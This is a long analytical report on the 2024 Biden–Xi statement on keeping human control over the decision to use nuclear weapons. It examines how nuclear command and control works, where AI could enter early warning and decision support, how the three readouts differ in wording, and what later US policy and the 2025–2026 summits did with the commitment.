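# Whether the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control over nuclear use will last

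## What was agreed in Lima and how nuclear decisions are made

The Lima statement is a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that the United States and China published after President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the account the White House (2024) issued that day, Biden and Xi endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence does not mention artificial intelligence (AI), although it appears between one on addressing the risks of AI in general and one on developing military AI prudently. China published its own account, with some differences in wording.

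Biden and Xi met for 90 minutes on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, their last meeting while Biden was president. The Public's Radio (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented it as an important first step towards handling a long-term strategic risk. Donald Trump had already won the election and would take office in January. The statement was a political commitment, meaning a promise between governments that is not binding in international law.

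### From sensor to launch

How much the promise covers depends on which part of a long process counts as "the decision". That process, called nuclear command and control, consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. Americans add "communications" to the name and shorten it to NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems must meet a requirement that officers call "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise. China has published far less about its own arrangements, so the steps described here are the American ones: detection, assessment, warning to leaders, preparation of options, decision, authentication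 and execution.

American early warning consists of satellites, ground radars and software that helps judge whether an attack is under way. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, describes satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and send it to the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs American nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then look for the missile in flight. They can find an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched.

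The radars matter because they work on a different physical principle from the satellites. American practice is to seek confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, known as dual phenomenology, because sunlight that triggers a false detection in an infrared camera should not trigger one in a radar. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examined the 2011 rules that Strategic Command released in redacted form, which newer rules may have replaced. The command divided the work into distinguishing real events from noise such as the aurora or solar glare, assessing whether an event threatens the United States or its allies, and notifying the command centres. It also acknowledged that the possibility of anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Operators can tune a system to miss fewer real events or to raise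 fewer false alarms, but improving one worsens the other.

Strategic Command balanced speed against accuracy differently for short-range missiles in a regional war. Their flight times are so brief that commanders accept more false reports to get warning sooner, while warning of an attack on North America has to be nearly free of error. Yet Hayes found that both kinds of warning use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations. Specialists call this entanglement, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, communications, bases or missiles, so a conventional strike can damage nuclear forces.

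If the warning officers are confident enough in what they see, they bring increasingly senior people into a secure conference call. In a sudden, massive attack, they would probably add the president immediately. Military and civilian advisers describe the situation, and the head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. Planners prepare most of these years ahead, and lawyers review them. The president has a simplified menu of them in a briefcase that a military aide carries everywhere. Strategic Command can also develop a new option during a crisis, but Knight-Boyle found that there would be time to plan only a small strike.

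The president gives the order in a few spoken words and reads a code from a card, which proves identity but does not unlock anything. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes. Land-based missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Five two-person crews watch over each group of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch them, so the other three could not stop a launch by refusing.

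All of this has to happen before the incoming missiles land. The Congressional Research Service puts their flight time at around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from submarines near the American coast. Some analysts estimate that the mechanical steps would leave the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. Radar confirmation arrives about ten minutes into the longer flight, and a president in a hurry could order a launch before then.

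### Where AI could enter

Software already does much of the work at both ends of this chain. Automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), so the open question is what newer machine learning would add. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, examined the American system part by part and found possible uses for AI in almost all of it. In detection and assessment, AI could combine satellite and radar data faster, separate warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. In later stages, it could forecast how a crisis might develop, recommend courses of action and reorder the list of targets as new intelligence arrived. It could also route messages around damaged parts of the network, and existing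 software already composes launch messages once a person has decided. Because much of the system is secret, Saltini and colleagues inferred a good deal from Strategic Command's stated priorities, hints in official documents and contractors' descriptions. Their study is therefore better evidence of where AI would fit than of what the Pentagon has installed.

Of these uses, early warning and decision support matter most for the Lima statement. Decision-support systems summarise a situation for leaders, or propose and rank their options, without giving the order. Both uses leave the final choice to a person, and American commanders insist that this will not change. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was central to modernising the system and that humans would still make the final decision on nuclear use.

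Such an arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a specified step cannot happen until a person acts. Cortino and Murphy (2026) point out in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that no legal framework requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. How much control this gives people also depends on which step requires a person to act. A president who has eight minutes, one assessment and a ranked list of three strikes is in the loop at the decision. But a machine may have produced the assessment and the ranking, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should make them doubt it.

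### Who decides

In the United States, the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The president need not consult anyone first, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Officers must refuse an illegal order, but CRS expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal.

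The ten-minute scenario is only one way an order could come about. A president could also be the first to raise the subject of nuclear weapons, with no missiles in the air. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that this would most likely happen in a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear-armed adversary. There would then be time for questions, new plans and legal review. A war over Taiwan fits that description, and American decision support might shape the choice there more than early warning would.

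In China, the top leadership of the Communist Party has authority over nuclear weapons and acts through the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, which Xi chairs. The commission should have seven members, but Xi's purges have removed most of them. When the party promoted General Zhang Shengmin to its Politburo on 29 October 2026, he was the only member left besides Xi, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Zhang also holds a post in the military's internal discipline system. The party will probably name a new commission in the autumn of 2027, when the current term ends, according to NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026).

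The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) argues that the commission has stopped being a forum for major military decisions and become an extension of Xi's will. If so, China's formally collective system now looks much like the American one. But this is an inference from who holds the commission's seats. Beijing has not published its launch procedure, and outsiders do not know whether Xi could give the order alone or would need other party leaders to agree.

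Either government could also authorise subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons if its leaders are dead or cut off. This arrangement, called predelegation, makes retaliation more certain but also makes unauthorised use more likely. An officer firing under this authority is still a human making a decision, so predelegation would satisfy the wording of the Lima statement even though the country's leader would not make that decision.

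### Firing on warning and waiting

The two countries have traditionally planned to decide on nuclear use at very different points. The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. The American term "launch under attack" means roughly the same thing. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. China has declared since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use them first, a policy known as no first use, and for decades it stored most of its warheads separately from their missiles. Its leaders expected to absorb a strike and retaliate later.

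Americans disagree about whether their country's readiness to launch nuclear weapons quickly is dangerous. Critics of prompt launch, whose case the Congressional Research Service sets out, point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that a president is already free to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. This answer is persuasive in peacetime but less so during a war, when an attack is plausible. It also assumes that the person or system preparing the assessment will present an ambiguous signal as ambiguous.

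China has been moving towards the American position. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, describes a posture that Chinese writers call early-warning counterstrike. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* likens it to launch on warning, since China would detect incoming missiles and fire back before the first of them exploded. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon report, Chinese satellites can reportedly spot an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. Large ground radars would provide a second source of warning. The Pentagon also thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles meant for this purpose, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly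 vulnerable* (2025). These estimates come from an adversary and are hedged in the original, and being able to fire on warning does not prove that China intends to do so.

Early-warning counterstrike is compatible with no first use only if the warning is correct, because retaliating against a false warning would be a first strike. A Chinese leader who waits for nuclear explosions on Chinese soil needs no software to know that an attack has happened, but one who plans to fire within half an hour of a launch depends on sensors and on whatever interprets their data. The shift therefore makes the decision that Xi agreed to keep under human control depend much more on early warning.

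### Three tests of durability

The statement could fail in three largely unrelated ways, so evidence about one of them is little help in judging the others.

The simplest way for the commitment to end is a change of government, because a political commitment needs no formal withdrawal and a new president can let it lapse by never mentioning it. The United States changed presidents two months after Lima. Xi remains in power, and ABC News reports that he is widely expected to secure a fourth term as party leader in 2027.

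AI could spread gradually through the chain of command without anyone breaking a promise. Each new system would be introduced to help an analyst or commander, and a person would still give the final order. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview whose guests include a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, treats the US-China agreement as only a starting point because AI is already beginning to enter command and warning systems in this way. Human control would have failed if a leader still made the decision but had neither the time nor the independent information to reject what the software presented.

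In a war, strikes on shared satellites, radars or communications could disable early warning or cut leaders off from their forces. Each loss would strengthen the case for predelegation or for faster, more automatic procedures. Military rules already allow some loosening of this kind. Hayes reports that Strategic Command's 2011 instruction requires an operator in the regional missile-warning system to take two separate actions in peacetime before releasing a missile report, to prevent mistakes. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce that to one.

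## What the published texts commit each side to

Whether any of these changes would break the promise depends on its wording, but Biden and Xi signed no joint text in Lima. The United States published one account of the meeting and China published two. All three accounts agree on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the surrounding text differs.

### The three accounts

The White House readout covers AI and nuclear weapons in three consecutive sentences. In the first, the leaders "affirmed" the need to deal with AI's dangers, make the technology safer and cooperate internationally. In the second, they "affirmed" the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the third, they "stressed" the need to consider potential risks carefully and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

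China's first account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), is shorter. It reports that the presidents affirmed the need for more international cooperation and for AI that benefits everyone, but omits the risks and safety of AI. It then says they "stressed" the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but omits the sentence on prudence in military AI.

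The ministry posted that account at 08:28 on 17 November. At 12:04 its spokesperson published a longer one, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included everything the first had left out. In this version, the presidents "affirmed" human control, as in the American text, and stressed the need for "a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain". The spokesperson listed all of this among the "common understandings" the two sides had reached in Lima.

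The nuclear sentence is identical after the verb in all three English texts. The spokesperson's passage on AI also follows the White House's almost point by point, so officials had probably agreed on it in advance. Sullivan did not dispute a reporter's remark that the two governments had obviously negotiated the nuclear sentence beforehand. The gap in the first Chinese account looks more like abridgement than refusal, since the spokesperson introduced the overview as further detail on a meeting China had already summarised.

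The difference between "stressed" and "affirmed" matters even less, because it does not appear in the Chinese text. In this passage, the readout that Han and Yang filed from Lima for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, uses *queren*, to confirm or affirm, and not the usual Chinese word for "stress". The nuclear commitment is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance, in which the presidents affirm that their countries need to cooperate more and that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

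That Chinese clause is slightly ambiguous. It could also mean that the two countries should keep to "the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would require people to control the use itself, including the steps after the order. But the ministry's own English translation has the ordinary meaning, and nothing else China published that day supports the wider one.

The clause does not name AI in either language, but both governments plainly had AI in mind. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which China's State Council posted on its English website, paraphrased it as human control "instead of AI". Renshaw and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024), explained it the same way. But taken literally, the clause applies to any machine that might make the decision, including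 Cold War electronics that nobody would call AI.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that China put the nuclear line at the end of the main part of its readout. It suggested that this might reflect Beijing's reluctance, since earlier reports had said the United States was pushing China towards such an agreement. The line's placement alone is weak evidence, and China's conduct in Seoul two months earlier is a better guide to what it was reluctant about.

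### What the sentence leaves out

The word "maintain" implies that both countries already have human control, so neither had to change its forces to comply. The leaders affirmed a "need" to maintain that control but did not write that they "will" maintain it. The "human" could be a president, a general or an officer with predelegated authority. "The decision" could mean the order to strike or the whole process leading up to it.

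The sentence does not mention early warning or software that advises leaders. Nor does it mention allies, although the United States extends nuclear protection to several countries near China and consults them about it. It makes no exception for war, but it does not confirm that the commitment would hold in one. It also does not provide for inspections, which is unsurprising given the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that limits on nuclear AI would be very hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections.

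Governments can make specific written commitments to human control of nuclear weapons. Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, promises "human political control" of British nuclear weapons "at all times", "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That sentence mentions AI, identifies whose control is meant and leaves no room for a wartime exception. It does not specify how much of the work before a decision people must do themselves.

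The Lima texts do not define "control". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that each country understands the term differently. Some may equate it with a human in the loop, while others may accept a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it first. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term for nuclear command, control and communications also refers mainly to software and applications, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure for warning, planning, deciding and directing forces. Two delegations could therefore agree to keep humans in control of a nuclear decision without having the same system in mind.

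### A promise without legal force

Sullivan described the result modestly when he spoke to reporters in Lima on the day of the meeting, according to the White House transcript. When a reporter asked for more detail, he replied that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to begin. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, though he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

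Sullivan also distinguished the statement from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He called it nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He said that responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards further steps, but that he was not predicting any and China would decide for itself. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether the Biden team had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

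At the same briefing Sullivan said the readout would present the sentence "as an agreement". In the readout's nuclear sentence, the leaders "affirmed" a need, and the word "agreed" does not appear. The choice of verb does not settle the sentence's legal status. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. The main question is whether the governments meant to create legal obligations.

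Informal documents are sometimes legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, because the ministers had signed a list of commitments. A government can also bind itself by a public statement, without an agreement. In 1974 the court ruled that France had to keep its public promises to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

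The Lima statement fits neither precedent well and counts as a political commitment. Biden and Xi signed nothing, and each government described the meeting in its own document. France had announced that it would stop a particular activity, while the Lima sentence records a shared view that something is necessary. Sullivan described a basic principle and had no assurance from the next administration, which also suggests that Washington did not intend to bind itself in law.

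Neither government can take the other to court for violating the 2024 statement, and no treaty body exists to hear a complaint. The Senate did not vote on the statement, and an American court would have no treaty to enforce. If one government suspected the other of automating a launch decision, it could complain privately, make a public accusation or stop observing the principle.

The same informality made the statement quick to conclude. Biden and Xi agreed to work on AI risk at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and they agreed on this sentence a year later. Breaking the commitment could still damage a government's credibility to some extent. In the Chinese readout, Xi says that China "has always honored its words" and warns the United States against saying one thing and doing another. Others could quote this back at him if China broke its commitment on nuclear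 weapons, although embarrassment would matter little in a war.

### Stricter American wording

The United States had already promised more than this, together with Britain and France, in a working paper dated 29 July 2022 for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the three governments' pledge that they "will maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Like the Lima sentence, this is a political commitment, but it uses a stronger verb and covers much more.

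"Informing" a decision includes the work that precedes it, such as judging whether an attack is under way and briefing the president. "Executing" it includes the steps that follow, from encoding the order to turning the launch keys. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published that October, repeated the idea with some changes. It promised that "in all cases" a human would be "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

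The Pentagon's passage on human control comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised launch. Just before it, the department says that American forces can withstand a first attack and that the country does not rely on launching under attack, although it keeps the ability to do so. It adds that the most plausible scenarios would allow "time for full deliberation". The Pentagon therefore presented human control as depending partly on time, and its confidence is weakest for a surprise attack, when the president might have only minutes.

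"In the loop" is also imprecise. The Arms Control Association traces the phrase to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise the specific targets. That definition works for a drone or a missile battery, but it leaves unclear what a person must do to be in the loop of an early-warning assessment. An officer might have to examine the radar data independently, or only press a button that forwards the software's conclusion.

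On 24 October 2024, three weeks before Lima, Biden turned the policy into an instruction to the government by issuing a national security memorandum on AI. The White House released its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) with it. Liang (2024) explains in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that agencies had to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses of AI, but could apply for an annual waiver if the requirements got in the way of critical operations. Other uses were prohibited with no waiver possible, including using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

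This is the strictest of the American texts. It prohibits removing a person, but an agency could add AI at every stage as long as someone remained at each critical action. Liang reports that the framework also permitted intelligence reports based solely on AI output if they carried a sufficient warning to the reader. Such a report could presumably reach a president during a nuclear crisis if officers handled it on the way. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the rules largely let agencies decide how to limit risks, without independent oversight. A later president could revoke both documents without asking Congress.

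After the Lima meeting, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Section 1638 declares it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. A "positive" action means that somebody has to do something before a launch can go ahead, so the power to veto a launch would not be enough.

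This provision is an act of Congress, so it is harder to undo than a presidential memorandum, but it covers less. The principle, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, concerns the execution of a decision the president has already made and no longer mentions "informing" that decision. The provision is also a declaration of policy that uses the word "should". A bill introduced in both houses in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Because the statute covers only what happens after the president decides, in January 2025 the American promise on early warning and advice still rested on policy documents that the next president could replace.

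### The document China would not endorse

Washington spent much of 2024 trying to get China to accept the broader formula. In May, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledge, as OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024) reported. Washington had an opportunity to win China's agreement on 10 September, when South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul on the responsible use of AI by armed forces.

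The summit's nonbinding closing document, the Blueprint for Action, used almost the same words as the three-power pledge, including the part about "informing and executing" decisions. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that 60 of the roughly 100 countries attending adopted it. According to Su and colleagues, these included the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the document.

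The document China refused to sign in Seoul was a general set of principles for military AI, with human control of nuclear weapons as one point among many. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), makes the refusal sound like a demand for machine-controlled weapons. China may have objected to another part of the document, or to a process that the United States and its allies had done much to shape. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, he said he could not speak to its decision-making.

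Even so, China did not join a text on human control of everything that informs and executes a nuclear decision, but 67 days later it accepted one on human control of the decision alone. The simplest explanation is that the shorter wording was easier for Beijing to accept, though a bilateral meeting may also have suited it better than a multilateral summit. American negotiators knew the longer formula well, since their own government had used it in October, but they settled for a sentence without it.

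The longer formula also met resistance outside China. Kimball notes that the first draft of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI contained it but the published version does not. Su and colleagues trace the omission to officials from countries without nuclear weapons, who feared that insisting on human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Negotiators could therefore drop the formula for reasons unrelated to early warning or decision support. This weakens the inference from the Lima wording only a little, because those officials took no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing.

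### Five systems under three readings

The practical meaning of the Lima statement is easier to see with particular machines. Suppose that either government builds one of five systems:

- software that declares an attack and alerts the leader directly;
- software that ranks the available strike options;
- software that writes a new strike plan during a crisis;
- a system that leaders switch on in advance and that fires by itself if certain conditions arise;
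- a system that launches automatically unless a person vetoes it.

The system that leaders switch on in advance has a historical model in Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s and Western writers nicknamed the "Dead Hand". It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. According to the best-known accounts, leaders would activate it in a crisis. It would then use shock-wave, light and radiation sensors to check whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, and would also check whether the high command had stopped communicating. If both had happened, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that flew over the country and broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles.

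Soviet planners also considered a version without the bunker crew, and former insiders disagree about how automatic the final system was. With a crew, Perimeter was an elaborate form of predelegation, because officers still had to choose. The table uses the version without a crew, in which the last human decision would be to switch the system on, perhaps days before it fired.

On a narrow reading of the Lima sentence, a person must order nuclear use but may do so in advance and attach conditions. On a middle reading, a person must order each use at the time it occurs. A broad reading adds the American requirement that people control the actions critical to informing and executing the order.

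| System | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software declares an attack and alerts the leader directly | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden unless officers assess the warning first |
| Software ranks strike options | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people review the ranking |
| Software writes a new strike plan | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if planners and lawyers check the plan |
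| Perimeter-type system without a crew, which leaders switch on in advance | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Automatic launch with a human veto | Doubtful | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The automatic system with a veto is doubtful even on the narrow reading because it is not clear that anyone orders the launch. A government could argue that switching the system on was the order. That is plausible if a leader switches it on during a crisis with a particular enemy in mind, but much less so if the system runs permanently, since nobody has then decided to use nuclear weapons against anyone. The veto might also be of little use if the operator has only a minute to work out what is happening.

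The Lima texts best support the middle reading. "Control over the decision" suggests that a person can still decide either way, which leaders cannot do if they have activated a crewless Perimeter and then died. The word "maintain" also supports this reading, because it refers to what the two countries already do, and as far as outsiders know, neither has a system that fires without someone giving an order at the time. This does not rule out the narrow reading, because neither government has published anything about when the human decision must take place. China could say that a leader who sets conditions in advance has controlled the decision. The texts exclude a machine that decides for itself much more clearly than one that carries out a conditional order.

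The meaning of "control" gives the broad reading some support. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous conventional weapons, which summarised governments' views that human operators should have enough information about the system and its circumstances, the freedom to exercise judgement and the ability to interrupt the system. A leader who receives an attack warning from software that no officer has checked may lack that information. Applying the same standard to nuclear weapons would extend the Lima sentence to early warning and advice.

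But the governments in those talks disagreed about what human control requires, and they were discussing other weapons. For conventional arms, the United States largely avoids the word "control" and refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The sentence on prudence in military AI does not support the broad reading either. It probably covers early warning and decision support, since both are military uses of AI, but it requires only care. A government could test such software thoroughly, deploy it and truthfully say it had been prudent. The best evidence against the broad reading is the missing phrase about "informing and executing", which one side had made its own policy and the other had recently declined to endorse. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) recommends that future talks work out how much human control is necessary, and at what level, which they would hardly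 need to do if Lima had settled it.

On the middle reading, the United States had already promised everything in the Lima sentence on nuclear use, while China had not. US policy also went considerably further. An American warning system that alerted the president without any officer assessing the data would have violated the policy in force in January 2025, but not the Lima statement. The Arms Control Association's survey of official positions contains no Chinese statement on the subject before Lima, so China's entire commitment consisted of that sentence and the vaguer one on military AI.

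## What both governments have said and done since 2024

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and inherited both the Lima statement and the stricter American rules. He has since met Xi four times, in Busan in October 2025 and then in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November 2026. Neither the Chinese documents from the last two meetings nor the declaration both governments published in Shenzhen repeats the Lima sentence. The nearest thing to a renewal is a television interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in general.

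### The American rules after Biden

On the first day of his new term, Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Biden had signed in 2023. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under that order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim of American dominance in AI. Revoking the order did not cancel the October 2024 memorandum, which the order had called for, but the review has left the memorandum's ban on removing the human in the loop insecure since then.

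Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act is harder to undo, since only Congress can repeal it, but it covers only the steps after the president has decided to use nuclear weapons. Congress could extend it. The Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the new majority could revive the 2023 bill to ban federal spending on autonomous nuclear launch, although Trump could veto the bill.

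General Cotton, the officer in charge of American nuclear forces, kept to the principle after Biden left office. In 2025 he assured Congress that humans would make the final decision on nuclear use. His assurance is about as strong as the Lima statement but weaker than the 2022 policy.

The United States has also become less willing to sign international texts on military AI. In February 2026, the third summit on the responsible use of AI by armed forces was held in A Coruña, Spain. About 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, but the United States and China did not. The United States had endorsed the declaration at the 2024 summit in Seoul, which China also declined to endorse.

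Washington's refusal does not show that it has given up human control of nuclear weapons, just as Beijing's refusal in Seoul did not show that China had. The Trump administration dislikes most international AI rules. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Still, American officials are now in a weaker position to urge China to match U.S. promises.

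### Two lists from Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua then published China's list of results in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House published the American list in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which the South Korean news agency Yonhap reported in detail.

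The two governments' lists are almost identical on AI. Both announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text scheduled the next exchange "by November 2026", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

They also use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he says "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list refers to AI throughout. This does not affect the Lima sentence, which does not name the technology.

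The only nuclear item on the Chinese list concerns Iran, which the two presidents agreed should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The White House went further, writing that Iran can never have one. Neither the Chinese list nor Yonhap's account of the American list mentions who or what may decide to use American or Chinese nuclear weapons. Yonhap noted that the White House left open whether the presidents had reaffirmed the goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea.

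Nuclear specialists use "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first, but in both lists the phrase describes the whole political relationship. Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Neither list connects the phrase to warning systems or launch procedures, and the rest of the lists is mostly about tariffs, drugs, coal and trade boards.

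In his opening remarks in Washington, Xi called on both countries to ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Although this resembles the Lima statement, Xi was talking about the development of a technology, while the Lima sentence is about the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could keep tight control of its AI laboratories and still build a missile system that fires by itself once leaders have switched it on.

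### A dialogue that belongs to the trade talks

American and Chinese officials had already held one session of the AI dialogue when the presidents announced it. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the session took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, shortly before the summit, and called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The two governments had held an earlier dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, so they were restarting stalled talks.

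The dialogue is part of the trade talks, which limits what it can do for the Lima statement. China's commerce ministry spoke for it, and Bessent led the preparatory meetings for the United States. These officials can discuss chips, cyberattacks and unsafe commercial models, but they do not run early-warning radars or nuclear forces. Unless military officers join, the dialogue is unlikely to settle what "control" means in a launch decision.

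The incident channel has a similar problem. Some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. A false alarm from AI in an early-warning system would be the most valuable thing to report, but also among the hardest, because reporting it would tell an adversary that the warning system was unreliable. If the two sides meant the channel for rogue commercial software, an officer dealing with a false alarm might not think of using it.

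The planned memorandum between the two militaries bears more directly on the nuclear problem. After the eight numbered items on its list, China added that the armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments plan to speed up this work. Officers could use such an arrangement to explain a missile test or a strike that had hit a shared radar. But the September announcement was only a promise to finish a document, and China has left American calls on existing hotlines unanswered in past crises.

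CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts there valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also stressed AI's importance to global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Her argument applies less to the Lima statement than to limits on AI in general, because neither country gains a commercial or military lead by letting a machine order a nuclear strike. It applies more to early warning and decision support, where faster software could be a real advantage.

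It is unclear whether the dialogue met again in November as planned. The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session. Yonhap had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might be the presidents' own meeting. If so, the governments kept to their timetable through a meeting between leaders, with no visible progress by the officials who would have to work out the details.

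### The declaration in Shenzhen

Trump returned to China for the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and on 19 November met Xi, then Xi and Vladimir Putin together. The three-way meeting produced an agreed text, which the Lima meeting had not. Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last of the four numbered points in Xinhua's text, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

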